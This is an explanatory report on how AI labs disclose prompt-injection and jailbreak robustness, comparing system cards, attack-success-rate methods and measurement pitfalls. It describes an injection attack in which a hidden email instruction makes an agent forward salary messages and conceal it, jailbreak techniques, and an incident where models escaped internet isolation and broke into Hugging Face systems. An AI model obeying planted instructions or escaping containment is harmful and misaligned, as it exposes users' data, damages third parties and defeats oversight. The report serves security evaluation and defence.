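# Transparency in AI security disclosures: what system cards and incident reports let outsiders compare and enforce

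## What AI labs publish about security, and who relies on it

AI security disclosures are documents in which AI labs, the companies that build large AI models, tell the public how easily an attacker can misuse those models, what protections are in place and what has gone wrong. The main one is the system card, which some labs call a model card. A lab publishes it with a new model to describe the model's tests, safeguards and known risks. A company's security chief reads these documents before giving an AI product access to the firm's email or code. A regulator reads them to judge whether a lab has kept its promises and obeyed the law. VentureBeat compared four labs' disclosures in June 2026 and found no industry standard for the measurements.

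Most published security figures are about prompt injection, an attack that makes a model follow instructions it should not. The attack does the most damage when the model is an agent.

### Agents and prompt injection

An AI agent is a model that acts through tools such as a browser, a code editor, an email account or a payment system. Definitions differ on borderline cases. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) included a product only if it could work with little supervision, break a broad goal into steps, change things on a computer and handle vague instructions. The ability to change things makes agents riskier than chatbots. If a chatbot writes malicious code, somebody still has to run it, whereas an agent can attack a website directly. Nearly all of the 30 agents in the index run on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models, so one lab's system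 card is relevant to many products that the lab did not make.

Suppose an employee asks an agent to summarise the morning's inbox. The agent opens each message, and the text goes into the model's input next to the employee's request. Below an ordinary greeting, one email from a stranger contains an instruction in white text on a white background. The instruction is to find recent messages about salaries, forward them to an outside address and leave this out of the summary. If the attack works, the model treats the instruction as part of its task and forwards the messages. It then writes a good summary, which is all the employee sees. The stranger needs no password or access to the agent. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes almost the same case. In OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025), the user asks the agent to reply to overnight email, and it ends up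 sharing bank statements.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), by David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why prompt injection works by contrasting it with an older attack. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can stop this with parameterised queries, which force the database to treat whatever comes through the form as data. A language model receives instructions and data as one run of text and predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), so nothing built into it separates a user's request from text written by a stranger. David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully cure prompt injection, and advises designers to limit what a system can do while it is handling text from outsiders.

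Labs have made the attack much less likely to succeed. On a benchmark of 1,130 attacks, chosen because they worked across several models, Anthropic puts the chance that a single attempt succeeds against Claude Opus 5 at 0.2%. The remaining risk still matters because an attacker can plant one text on a public web page and try it on every agent that visits.

The inbox attack is an *indirect* prompt injection because the instruction is in content that the agent reads. In a *direct* injection, the user types the instruction, hoping to override the product developer's rules. A jailbreak also comes from the user, but with a different aim. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) defines jailbreaks as prompts designed to get around a model's training to refuse and obtain harmful help, for instance with a biological weapon. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but the victim in an indirect injection,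 so a firm that wants an email agent needs the injection results even if the model scores well against jailbreaks.

Labs also add safeguards, which are protections around a model that are separate from its training. In many of its products, Anthropic runs probes that check incoming content for anything resembling a planted instruction. Some products add a classifier, a second program that blocks dangerous actions the model attempts. In the inbox case, the probe might catch the stranger's email, and if it failed, the classifier might still stop the forwarding. This distinction between model and safeguards matters when reading a system card, because a lab can test the model alone, the product with its safeguards, or both.

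### Vulnerabilities and incidents

A vulnerability is a reproducible weakness that an attacker could use, whether or not anyone has. An incident is an event in which a system caused or nearly caused harm, or acted outside its permitted limits.

The security firm Aim Security discovered EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a company's mail and documents. An attacker could make Copilot send out private data without any action by the user, according to SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Microsoft rated the flaw critical. Willison (2025), a programmer and blogger, recognized a combination found in a dozen other products: access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text, and a route for sending data out. Aim told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025, and the public learned of it in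 June, after it was fixed. Microsoft reported no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the best-known incident of 2026, which involved no planted email. During internal cybersecurity tests in July, several of the company's models got around the controls that cut them off from the internet, then broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI attributes this to the models acting against the goals of their assigned tasks while running under reduced safeguards. The models exploited vulnerabilities along the way, as often happens in incidents, but vulnerabilities and incidents call for different reports. A customer with a vulnerable product needs to know whether to install a fix, while a company whose systems were broken into needs to know what the intruder took.

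### The documents

Five kinds of document carry most of what labs disclose.

| Document | What prompts it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| System card | The release of a model | Test results, safeguards and known risks for that model |
| Safety framework | The lab's own policy decisions | Levels of dangerous capability, and the protections the lab promises at each |
| Risk report | A regular schedule | The lab's judgement of the risk from all its models together, after safeguards |
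| Vulnerability notice | A flaw in a product, usually once a fix exists | The product, the severity and what customers must do |
| Incident report | An event | What happened, why, and what the lab has changed |

The first three are linked. Anthropic's framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, requires each system card to state whether the new model changes the assessment in the latest risk report. Risk reports are supposed to contain more than scores. *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* (Samadi, 2026) lists some of the contents these reports must include, such as how harm could occur, evidence that the protections work, and the risk that remains with those protections in place.

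The frameworks deal with catastrophic risks, so they cover prompt injection poorly. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity capability and AI self-improvement, and requires stronger safeguards when a model crosses a threshold in one of them. It does not track resistance to prompt injection. A lab could therefore stay within those thresholds while releasing an agent that any competent attacker can hijack, and a regulator looking for broken promises would have little basis for action.

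AI labs tend to publish incident reports in stages. OpenAI (2026) published a first notice about Hugging Face on 21 July and added to it on 29 July. The full technical report followed on 26 August and ran to 37 pages, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). On the same day, two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis that OpenAI had requested and limited to the events of 7 to 13 July.

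### How the cards grew

System cards grew out of the model card, a record of one or two pages that Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* to accompany every released model. Their examples covered a smile detector and a detector of toxic comments, with error rates broken down by groups such as age and race. They wanted the cards to help people compare models before choosing one, and to help policymakers see how a system might fail. According to Promptfoo's *System cards go hard*, OpenAI used the name "system card" for its image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022 and for GPT-4 in March 2023. The documents have since grown much longer. Workroom Productions' *How do LLM Makers Assess their Models?* (2026) counts six pages of assessment in Anthropic's June 2024 card for Claude 3.5. The Claude 4 card of May 2025 had 120 pages, nearly three times the length of its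 predecessor according to Willison (2025). The June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 had 319, according to the review *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

Google took a different approach with Gemini 3 Pro, publishing a short model card, a separate safety report and a supplement on methods. Neither arrangement is obviously better. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026) argues that long documents can also obscure information, and that a good document lets an outsider trace the reasoning from a measured behaviour to a safety claim and then to the remaining risk.

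The cards also change after publication. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra had six change-log entries within four weeks of its release in September 2026. One entry corrected health-test scores that came from a misconfigured run. Anyone who copies a figure into a purchasing file should also copy the version date.

### The security chief and the regulator

A security chief has to choose a product and then configure it, a step that gets less attention but may matter as much. Configuring an agent includes deciding whether it may send email without asking, whether it browses while logged in to the company's accounts, and which folders it can open. VentureBeat calls system cards "a buyer's only first-party evidence" on prompt injection, and they can help a buyer who finds the relevant figures. In Anthropic's browser tests of Claude Opus 4.8 with extended reasoning switched on, 31.5% of prompt injection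 attempts succeeded without safeguards and 0.5% with them. The lower figure applies to Anthropic's own products. A firm that connects to the model through the API, the interface for programmers, doesn't get those safeguards, so two companies using the same model can face very different risks. The figures also depend on the surface, meaning the kind of environment in which the attack reaches the agent (coding, browser, computer use or tool use). A company that wants an agent to book travel on the web therefore can't rely on a good result in coding.

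A regulator needs to know whether a lab ran the tests it promised, applied the protections its framework calls for, and reported incidents on time. Labs now write some of their documents partly for regulators. Anthropic, for example, keeps a separate compliance framework for California's law on frontier AI and for the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. Labs can use the EU code, which is voluntary, to show that they meet their legal duties under the EU's AI Act.

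### Comparability and accountability

These two readers need different things from a published figure, and each need supplies a test.

Buyers need figures they can compare. Two figures are comparable if the difference between them reflects a difference between the systems and not between the tests, which requires measuring the same quantity under known conditions. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a clinical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, against 40% on the standard one. These rates describe the patients in the trial, but the claim that the new treatment is better is about patients in general, for whom the rates are only estimates. If the 65% were survival after two years instead, the two rates would estimate different things, and adding more patients would not make them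 comparable.

Attack success rates, the share of attacks in a test that made the model do what the attacker wanted, are estimates in this sense. The observed rate *A* estimates α, the unknown probability that an attack succeeds under a given threat model. Chouldechova and colleagues say that a threat model must specify what counts as success, what goals the attacker might have, and what resources and constraints the attacker has. For the inbox agent, that means deciding whether forwarding a message counts as success if it contained nothing private, which kinds of theft or sabotage to try, and how many emails the stranger may send. Two rates are worth comparing when their αs are comparable (conceptual coherence) and each *A* soundly measures its α (measurement validity). A grading program that mistakes refusals for successes would fail on measurement validity even if both labs had agreed on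 every definition.

This standard is strict, but it can be met. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimated what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak four labs' models reliably under identical conditions. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. These results can be compared directly, but many others cannot, even when they come from a single company. OpenAI warns that safety scores in its older cards are generally not directly comparable with those in its latest ones, because its policies, graders and datasets have changed.

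The regulator's test is accountability, which requires a specific claim, a way for outsiders to check it, timely publication, and a consequence if the claim is false or late. The summary of OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra describes the model as "significantly more robust to prompt injections" than GPT-5.6 Sol, which is too vague to disprove. The card later makes a specific claim, that the rate at which the model withstood indirect attacks rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. But this is hard for outsiders to check, because the attacks came from GPT-Red, the automated attacker OpenAI uses in its internal evaluations, and repeating the result would require the same attacker and settings. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of cards from three labs, found that outsiders could not reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest benchmark results and that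 similar practices were widespread in the industry.

The timing of a disclosure matters most after an incident. Hugging Face disclosed its break-in on 16 July 2026 without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI announced five days later that its models were behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Whether that was quick depends on when OpenAI knew and what rule applied. A regulator can fine a lab, or a customer can cancel a contract, but either needs a claim definite enough to have been broken.

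A figure can be enforceable but not comparable, or the reverse. If a lab promised a maximum attack rate on its own private test, let an auditor rerun the test and paid a penalty for exceeding that rate, the regulator could enforce the promise, but the security chief still could not compare the rate with a rival's. FAR.AI's ranking lets a buyer compare the four models but does not oblige any lab to fix anything.

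## How a published attack success rate is made

To measure an attack success rate, a testing team gives an AI agent ordinary tasks, plants instructions in what the agent reads, and counts how often it follows the planted instructions. The team first has to choose the scenarios, the attacker, the number of attempts, the safeguards and the definition of success, and then how to combine the results. A lab can change its rate substantially through any of these choices without changing the model.

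### Setting up the test

A scenario consists of a task for the agent, a place where the attacker's text appears and an action the attacker wants. For example, an agent might be asked to summarise an inbox that includes a stranger's email telling it to forward messages about salaries. Some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. If the agent in this example has no tool for sending mail, the success rate will be zero even if the model follows every instruction it reads. Testers can also raise the rate by making sure that the agent always encounters the attack, as Anthropic did in its browser test of Claude Opus 5. In ordinary use, an agent may never open the page containing the attack.

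The success rate also depends on the attacker's goal. A model that mistakes a stranger's instruction for the user's may still refuse to wire money abroad, because the request looks like fraud. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) wanted to measure only whether models obey text they should treat as data, so in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* they gave their attacker goals that need not be harmful. In one scenario, a user books a tutoring session and the attacker tries to make the agent record a blood pressure reading. Harmless goals should raise the rate, since the model's only reason to refuse is that the user didn't ask for the action.

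In the simplest tests, the testers replay a file of old attacks. A person or program that adapts its attacks to the model's behavior is stronger, and extra information makes it stronger still. In Kurakin and colleagues' tests, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted attack in 61% of scenarios when the attacker could read its reasoning, compared with 73% when the reasoning was hidden.

Extra attempts also help the attacker, though some methods gain much more from them than others. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, compared eight ways of jailbreaking three small models that anyone can download. On one model, a method that keeps rewording the request beat a science-fiction template by 32 percentage points. The rewording method could collect up to 25 responses per request and the template only one. When both could collect at most five, the rewording method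 trailed by 50 points. (The change also cut the number of separate searches, so the limit on responses may not explain the whole reversal.)

Safeguards usually lower the attack success rate. Kurakin and colleagues switched them off when testing Gemini, so their figures describe the model alone. Some safeguards change which model answers. Anthropic kept classifiers running in the tests for its later Claude Fable 5.1 card. These classifiers can send risky cybersecurity or biology requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8, so the older model contributes to the score.

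The evaluator then has to decide what counts as success. With agents, a program can compare the agent's actions with the attacker's target. Kurakin and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the agent called the right tool with almost exactly the right details, so a blood pressure entry with one wrong number counts as a failure. In the public competition that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, most scenarios also required the agent to hide the attack from the user. A second model graded the agent's final message to the user, and if the message revealed the attack, it counted as a failure even if the agent had forwarded the salary emails. This requirement lowers the success rate.

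Jailbreak tests are harder to check because the output is free text. One attack that Nguyen and colleagues tried translates a harmful request into a language such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic. Its measured success rate was 96.0% when the checker only looked for refusal phrases, and 2.7% when a language model judged whether the answer was specific and convincing. For one of the three models, 31 of the 50 final responses only translated the request back into English. Chouldechova and colleagues add that a checker can bias a comparison if it makes more mistakes with one system than with another.

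### Three ways of counting

The testers now have a grid of successes and failures. Suppose the test has *n* scenarios with *m* attempts in each, and let *p*ᵢ be the chance that a single attempt succeeds in scenario *i*. Testers commonly use three rates.

| Rate | Meaning | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt-level | Share of all attempts that succeeded | successes ÷ (*n* × *m*) |
| Scenario-level | Share of scenarios with at least one success | scenarios broken ÷ *n* |
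| *k*-attempt | Estimated chance of at least one success in *k* attempts | average of 1 − (1 − *p*ᵢ)^*k* over the scenarios |

If the testers double the number of attempts and the attacks stay equally good, the attempt-level rate should barely change. The scenario-level rate can only stay the same or rise, so it means little unless the lab also reports *m*. In effect, it estimates the *k*-attempt rate at *k* = *m*.

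Even the attempt-level rate depends on what testers count as an attempt. The contestants that Dziemian and colleagues studied could try an attack in a chat and see the agent's response before submitting the attack for judging. The 8,648 successful attacks make up 3.2% of the 271,588 chats but 12.8% of the 67,634 submissions. Dziemian and colleagues calculate their rate from the chats.

### When the attacker keeps trying

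A reader who has only an attempt-level rate may want to know what happens if the attacker tries again and again. There is a textbook formula for this. If every attempt succeeds with the same probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, all *k* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. At least one therefore succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With *p* at 1%, as Nguyen and colleagues work out, an attacker who makes 90 attempts has about a 60% chance of success.

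The formula can be badly wrong when applied to a real system card. In the computer-use test of Claude Opus 5, where the agent works through a screen, mouse and keyboard, Anthropic allowed 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios. With thinking on, meaning that the model reasons at length before it acts, 0.54% of attempts succeeded, or about 15 of 2,800. The formula puts the chance of breaking a scenario within 200 attempts at 1 − (1 − 0.0054)^200, or roughly 66%, so the attacker should have broken about nine of the 14. Instead, all 15 successes were in one scenario, where about 7.5% of attempts worked.

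The formula fails here because the scenarios differ. Once an attacker has broken a scenario, further successes there raise the attempt-level rate without breaking another scenario. The table below compares the two ways of calculating the *k*-attempt rate for this test.

| Attempts (*k*) | Same 0.54% chance in every scenario | 7.5% chance in one scenario, zero in the other 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54% | 0.54% |
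| 10 | 5.3% | 3.9% |
| 50 | 24% | 7.0% |
| 200 | 66% | 7.1% |

Whenever success chances differ between scenarios, putting the average into the formula overstates the *k*-attempt rate for any *k* above 1. (The curve flattens as *p* rises, so the average of the curve lies below the curve at the average.)

The 7% is an average over 14 scenarios that no single company faces in equal measure. A firm whose use resembles the broken scenario should start from 7.5% per attempt, or a 54% chance of at least one success in ten attempts, but Anthropic's table does not identify that scenario. The zeros in the right-hand column are also estimates, since 200 straight failures are compatible with a success rate of up to about 1.5% per attempt.

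VentureBeat reported a similar pattern for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. In computer use without safeguards, the attack success rate was 17.8% after one attempt and 78.6% after 200. The formula gives a rate above 99% after 30. With safeguards, the rate after 200 attempts was 57.1%. The two 200-attempt rates equal 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14, so if that test also had 14 scenarios, all 200 attempts failed in three of them even without safeguards.

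It is possible to do better than the textbook formula. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, let the chance of success vary from case to case according to a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for probabilities. For large *k*, the *k*-attempt rate is then approximately

1 − *C* × *k*^(−α)

Here *C* is a constant and α depends on how many cases are almost immune. When there are many such cases, α is small and extra attempts help the attacker little. From 100 attempts per case, Feng and colleagues predicted the rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of less than two percentage points, compared with about 12 points for a simpler method.

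They also found that the ranking of two attacks can reverse as the number of attempts grows. One jailbreak method did worse than another against GPT-4.1-mini on the first attempt but better by the fifteenth. However, their model assumes that attempts are independent. An attacker that studies its failures may do better on its hundredth attempt than on its first, and then neither formula applies.

### Claude Opus 5 on three surfaces

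Anthropic's July 2026 card has attempt-level and scenario-level rates for coding, computer use and browsing, each with and without safeguards.

| Surface and size of test | Thinking | Attempts, no safeguards | Scenarios, no safeguards | Attempts, safeguards on | Scenarios, safeguards on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, 40 scenarios × 200 attempts | On | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| | Off | 0.41% | 8 of 40 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
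| Computer use, 14 × 200 | On | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 0.25% | 1 of 14 |
| | Off | 0.39% | 1 of 14 | 0.43% | 1 of 14 |
| Browser, 129 × 10 | On | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| | Off | 4.30% | 15 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |

The coding and computer-use tests use only Anthropic's probes as safeguards. The browser test uses "auto mode", which combines the probes with the action-blocking classifier.

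The attacker in coding and computer use is Shade, an automated tool from the security company Gray Swan. It combines search, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and advice from human attackers. Gray Swan's *Close the AI Attack Surface* advertises Shade as an attacker that adapts and escalates, alongside a product the company sells to block the attacks Shade finds.

The strength of Shade's attacks on Opus 5 depends on how Shade was trained. For the coding test, Gray Swan trained Shade on the same 40 scenarios it would later attack, which should raise the attack success rate. But Gray Swan trained it against earlier Claude models, which should lower the rate, because Opus 5 may no longer have the weaknesses Shade learned to exploit. For the computer use test, Shade optimised its attacks directly against the test cases.

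The browser attacks came from professional red-teamers, who attack systems to find their flaws. Anthropic explains in its later card that its browser attacks were first developed against Claude Opus 4.7 and then tried on newer models. If the July test used the same attacks, nobody had tailored them to Opus 5.

Probes cut the number of broken coding scenarios from 13 to 4. In computer use with thinking on, they halved the number of successful attempts, but attackers still broke one scenario. With thinking off, the attack success rate was slightly higher with probes than without, but the difference was one success in 2,800 attempts, which Anthropic treats as noise.

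The rows for different surfaces are hard to compare. With thinking on and no safeguards, the success rate per attempt is nearly seven times as high in browsing as in coding, but the share of scenarios broken is lower, at 9% in browsing and 33% in coding. The browser attackers had only 10 attempts per scenario while Shade had 200, and the attacks and tasks also differed.

The unprotected browser row also comes from a setup that no customer uses. Anthropic ran the test in its Claude Cowork product, where probes are always on for customers, but turned them off to see how the model behaves without them.

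A later result shows how much the set-up matters. In the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic gave new coding figures for Opus 5, again from 40 scenarios with 200 attempts each. With thinking on and no probes, 2.68% of attempts succeeded, and at least one attempt succeeded in 27 of the 40 scenarios. The success rate per attempt was almost five times the July figure, and about twice as many scenarios had a successful attack.

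Gray Swan had by then discovered that runs labelled "without thinking" in earlier cards had used thinking, which casts doubt on the "Off" rows for Shade in the table above. But the mislabelling can't by itself explain a jump in the results with thinking on. Some of the rise may have come from the handover to Opus 4.8, which the later tests also allowed and which is much easier to attack in coding.

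### No successes in 129 scenarios

The zero in the browser test attracted the most attention. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* noted that the result depends on auto mode, but its headline claimed much more than the statistics support.

Suppose the 129 scenarios were a random sample of the situations a browser agent meets, and let *q* be the share of all such situations in which an attacker would succeed within ten attempts. The chance of seeing no successes is (1 − *q*)^129. That chance is 5% when *q* is about 2.3%, so the test would rule out any true rate above 2.3% at 95% confidence. Dividing three by the number of scenarios gives approximately the same bound. To lower the bound to 0.1%, Anthropic would need about 3,000 scenarios with no successes.

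Attempts within one scenario tend to succeed or fail together, as they did in computer use, so the bound should not be calculated from the 1,290 attempts instead. Doing so would give 0.23%.

Anthropic curated the 129 scenarios rather than sampling them at random, choosing environments with high-quality attacks that the agent was certain to see. The 2.3% is therefore only a rough guide to ordinary browsing, where the true figure could be higher or lower. Most web pages contain no attack, which makes ordinary browsing safer than the test, but a trick missing from the scenarios might work nearly every time. The result gives a buyer good reason to keep auto mode on, but it is weak evidence of how well auto mode would stop an attacker who has studied it and written an attack to get past it.

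### Static tests and adaptive attackers

A static test replays a fixed set of attacks, while an adaptive attacker changes its attacks based on how the model responds. The best-known demonstration of the difference is *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The team tried to break 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero.

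Nasr and colleagues' automated attacks all follow the same loop. The attacker proposes text, scores how well it worked, and uses the most promising versions to write the next batch. They built versions based on reinforcement learning, on a language model that rewrites earlier attempts, and on gradients (calculations from inside the model that show which changes would help). They also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants and $20,000 in prizes. They got success rates above 90% against most of the defences.

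The results below come from 80 scenarios in AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated office and travel tasks. The static test used a single attack template, and the adaptive search could query the system up to 800 times.

| System | Static test | Adaptive search | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini, no defence | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| GPT-5 Mini with Spotlighting | 0% | 47% | 73.5 |
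| Gemini 2.5 Pro with PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 |

Spotlighting marks external text so that the model can avoid following instructions in it. PIGuard screens incoming text for attacks. MELON reruns the agent with a dummy request in place of the user's and flags an attack if the agent takes the same actions.

Part of the gap between the columns comes from the number of attempts, since one template was compared with hundreds of tries. But among successful searches, the median number of queries was below 75 in all four cases, which is a small burden for an attacker.

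Human participants did even better than the automated search. On 29 scenarios that both attacked, the search broke 69%, and at least one person broke each one. This comparison favors the humans, because the search tried each scenario only once while up to several hundred people worked on it. The best individual who attempted all 29 broke 75%.

The competition also shows why the choice of rate matters. Only 0.4% of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro with thinking on and MELON protecting it. A lab could truthfully publish that figure even though somebody had beaten the challenge.

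Nasr and colleagues show that a low attack success rate on a static test is weak evidence of security. They warn that their figures for the 12 defences are not necessarily comparable, because no common test procedure existed and they followed the one in each defence's original paper. They also left out designs in which the agent fixes its plan before reading any outside text, because attacks on those would have failed in most of the scenarios. Such designs suit fewer tasks, but they show that a near-zero rate can sometimes be accurate.

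Later work has mostly supported them. In *PISmith*, Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker by reinforcement learning and found that leading defences remained vulnerable across 13 benchmarks. But the models themselves have become much harder to attack. Kurakin and colleagues say that the old static attacks had stopped working on leading models by mid-2025, and that by autumn 2026 attacks collected from human competitions were close to useless against recent Gemini models and some Claude models.

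They then built a stronger attacker from 16 AI agents in eight teams. The agents share notes and a leaderboard of the best attacks so far, and have a combined 320 tries per scenario. The scenarios were 100 synthetic tutoring tasks. When older Gemini Flash models played the attacker, Gemini 4 Argon held out for 150 tries in all or nearly all scenarios. When Argon attacked a copy of itself, the copy held out in 87% of scenarios after 150 tries and 66% after 320.

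So the same model, tested on the same tasks with the same definition of success, can have an attack success rate of about 0%, 13% or 34%. These figures are for the model without its outside safeguards, and for goals that need not be harmful, so a Gemini product should have a lower rate. But they suggest that a published rate goes out of date as attackers get access to better models, even if the lab changes nothing.

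### Test attackers and real attackers

Labs can reasonably reply to alarming figures that test attackers have advantages most real ones lack. Anthropic calls the assumptions behind its tests deliberately permissive. The test attacker can optimise against the exact scenarios and make many attempts, while a real attacker usually doesn't know how the target's agent is set up and risks detection with every failure. Contestants in the study by Dziemian and colleagues could read the whole conversation before the attack and knew which action they had to trigger. A stranger emailing a target normally knows neither the conversation nor the required action, and may never learn whether the attack worked.

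The reply has a weakness, though. *Learning to Inject* (2026), by Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, points to attackers who optimise offline in environments they control. A criminal could subscribe to the same email agent, test a thousand versions of an attack on it in a mock inbox, and send victims only the version that worked. This is easiest with a mass-market product that behaves much the same for everybody, and hardest with an agent a company has built around its own private tools. A security chief choosing a standard browser agent should therefore take the many-attempt figures seriously.

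Dziemian and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on agents' vulnerability to single-turn attacks, but this holds only for attackers no better than their contestants. The competition excluded multi-turn attacks, and Kurakin and colleagues have since shown how much further a more capable attacker can get.

None of these rates gives the chance of a breach at a particular company. Suppose a firm's agent reads a million outside messages a year, one in 10,000 of them carries an attack, and 0.5% of those attacks succeed. The firm should expect one successful attack every two years. A system card can supply only the 0.5%, and only for attacks like those in the test. The firm has to estimate the other two numbers from its own traffic, and its estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

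The damage from a successful attack is even harder to estimate. A test usually counts a forwarded lunch menu and a forwarded payroll file as one success each. The damage also depends on how the firm has configured the agent and how soon somebody notices the attack.

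## Why the labs' figures do not line up

Each lab designs its own tests, so two published rates can differ widely even when the products are equally secure. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that a comparison is fair only if the rates estimate comparable quantities and each test measures its quantity soundly. The figures available from four large labs in spring 2026 fail the first condition. Since then, Anthropic and OpenAI have both reported results from the same outside test, so a few comparisons between them are possible.

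### How comparisons go wrong

Chouldechova and colleagues found unsound comparisons in published studies of jailbreaks. In one study, Huang and colleagues reported that their method broke Llama 2 13B on 89% of harmful requests, against 31% for an older method called GCG. They gave GCG one answer per request. For their own method, they collected 392 answers per request, eight under each of 49 settings that control how randomly the model picks its words. They then used a scoring program to choose the most promising answer and checked whether it was harmful. Even if each answer had only a 1% chance of being harmful, 392 answers would include at least one harmful answer 98% of the time. The two rates measure different things, so the 58-point gap is not evidence that the newer method is better.

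Chouldechova and colleagues then reran part of the experiment on two Llama 2 models, this time collecting 49 answers per request under every setting. The chance that a single answer succeeded stayed at about 20%, except at the most random settings, but the chance of at least one success in 49 rose with randomness. More random settings gave a small chance of success to many requests that had almost none at less random settings, and over 49 answers that small chance becomes a large one.

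Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreaks, allowing about 50 tries each, and the best scored 88% on Llama 2 7B. Chouldechova and colleagues got 83% by simply asking the plain harmful question 50 times with the model's sampling set to be very random. The two teams used different graders, so the five-point gap means little, but most of the other jailbreaks in the earlier comparison scored below 60%.

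Two tests meant to measure the same quantity can still fail to measure it. Chu and colleagues' 160 test requests were supposed to violate AI companies' usage policies. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that, of the ten requests about political activities, one clearly violated OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were harmless. If a model answers a harmless request, the test wrongly counts a successful attack.

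Graders cause trouble too. Suppose a grader catches a share *t* of the true successes and wrongly counts a share *f* of the failures as successes. If the true success rate is α, the expected measured rate is

*t*α + *f*(1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which half of all attacks succeed against each of two systems, and the grader judges 80% of the outputs from each correctly. The grader still reports a success rate of 60% for one system and 46% for the other, because it makes different kinds of mistakes on each. For the first system, it counts 90% of successful attacks (*t* = 0.9) and 30% of failed ones (*f* = 0.3) as successes. For the second, it counts 76% (*t* = 0.76) and 16% (*f* = 0.16). They also cite a real case in which two graders often mistook a safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made that mistake with other models.

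False positives distort the measured success rate most when the true rate is low. If attacks succeed 0.2% of the time and the grader wrongly counts 1% of failures as successes, the measured rate is about 1.2%, six times the true rate. Agent tests are less prone to this error because a program can usually check what the agent did. Dziemian and colleagues used such checks in 39 of their 41 scenarios.

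The two conditions are demanding, and a security chief may have to choose a product before any lab meets them. A flawed comparison can still help if the buyer knows which product the flaw favours. If the other product still does better, the buyer can trust the ranking but not the size of the gap.

### Four disclosures from spring 2026

VentureBeat set four labs' prompt injection disclosures side by side after Anthropic published its card for Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May.

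| Lab and product | Published result | Attacks used | Target of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% of attempts succeeded | Professional red-teamers, 129 web environments | Browser agent with safeguards off |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Robustness score of 0.963 | Attacks already known to OpenAI | Connectors |
| Google, Gemini 3 | No rate | None reported | None reported |
| Meta, LlamaFirewall | Success rate cut from 17.6% to 1.75% | AgentDojo, 97 tasks | Protective software around a model |

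The first two rows come from different tests. OpenAI replayed known attacks through connectors, which link an assistant to services such as email, while Anthropic's red-teamers attacked an agent that was reading web pages. OpenAI's score counts attacks resisted, so subtracting it from one gives a failure rate of 3.7%. This matches the 3.70% that Anthropic reported in July for Opus 5 in a browser without safeguards, but only by coincidence. A buyer cannot use either figure to judge how the other lab's product would do against the same attacks.

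VentureBeat's 31.5% matches Anthropic's own figures. The Opus 5 card repeats it and reports that the attacks succeeded in 81 of the 129 environments. It is the worse of two results; the rate with thinking off was 17.8%. VentureBeat overstates the test when it describes the browser attacker as adapting in real time. If the May test reused the attacks Anthropic had developed against Opus 4.7, the contrast with OpenAI's known attacks is smaller than it looks.

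According to a VentureBeat comparison, Google's model card for Gemini 3 claimed "increased resistance to prompt injections" and described improvements over earlier models, but gave no absolute rates that buyers could compare. Kurakin and colleagues have since published figures for newer Gemini models, including Gemini 4 Argon, but these don't fill the gap because they come from tests with an unusually strong attacker whose goals need not be harmful.

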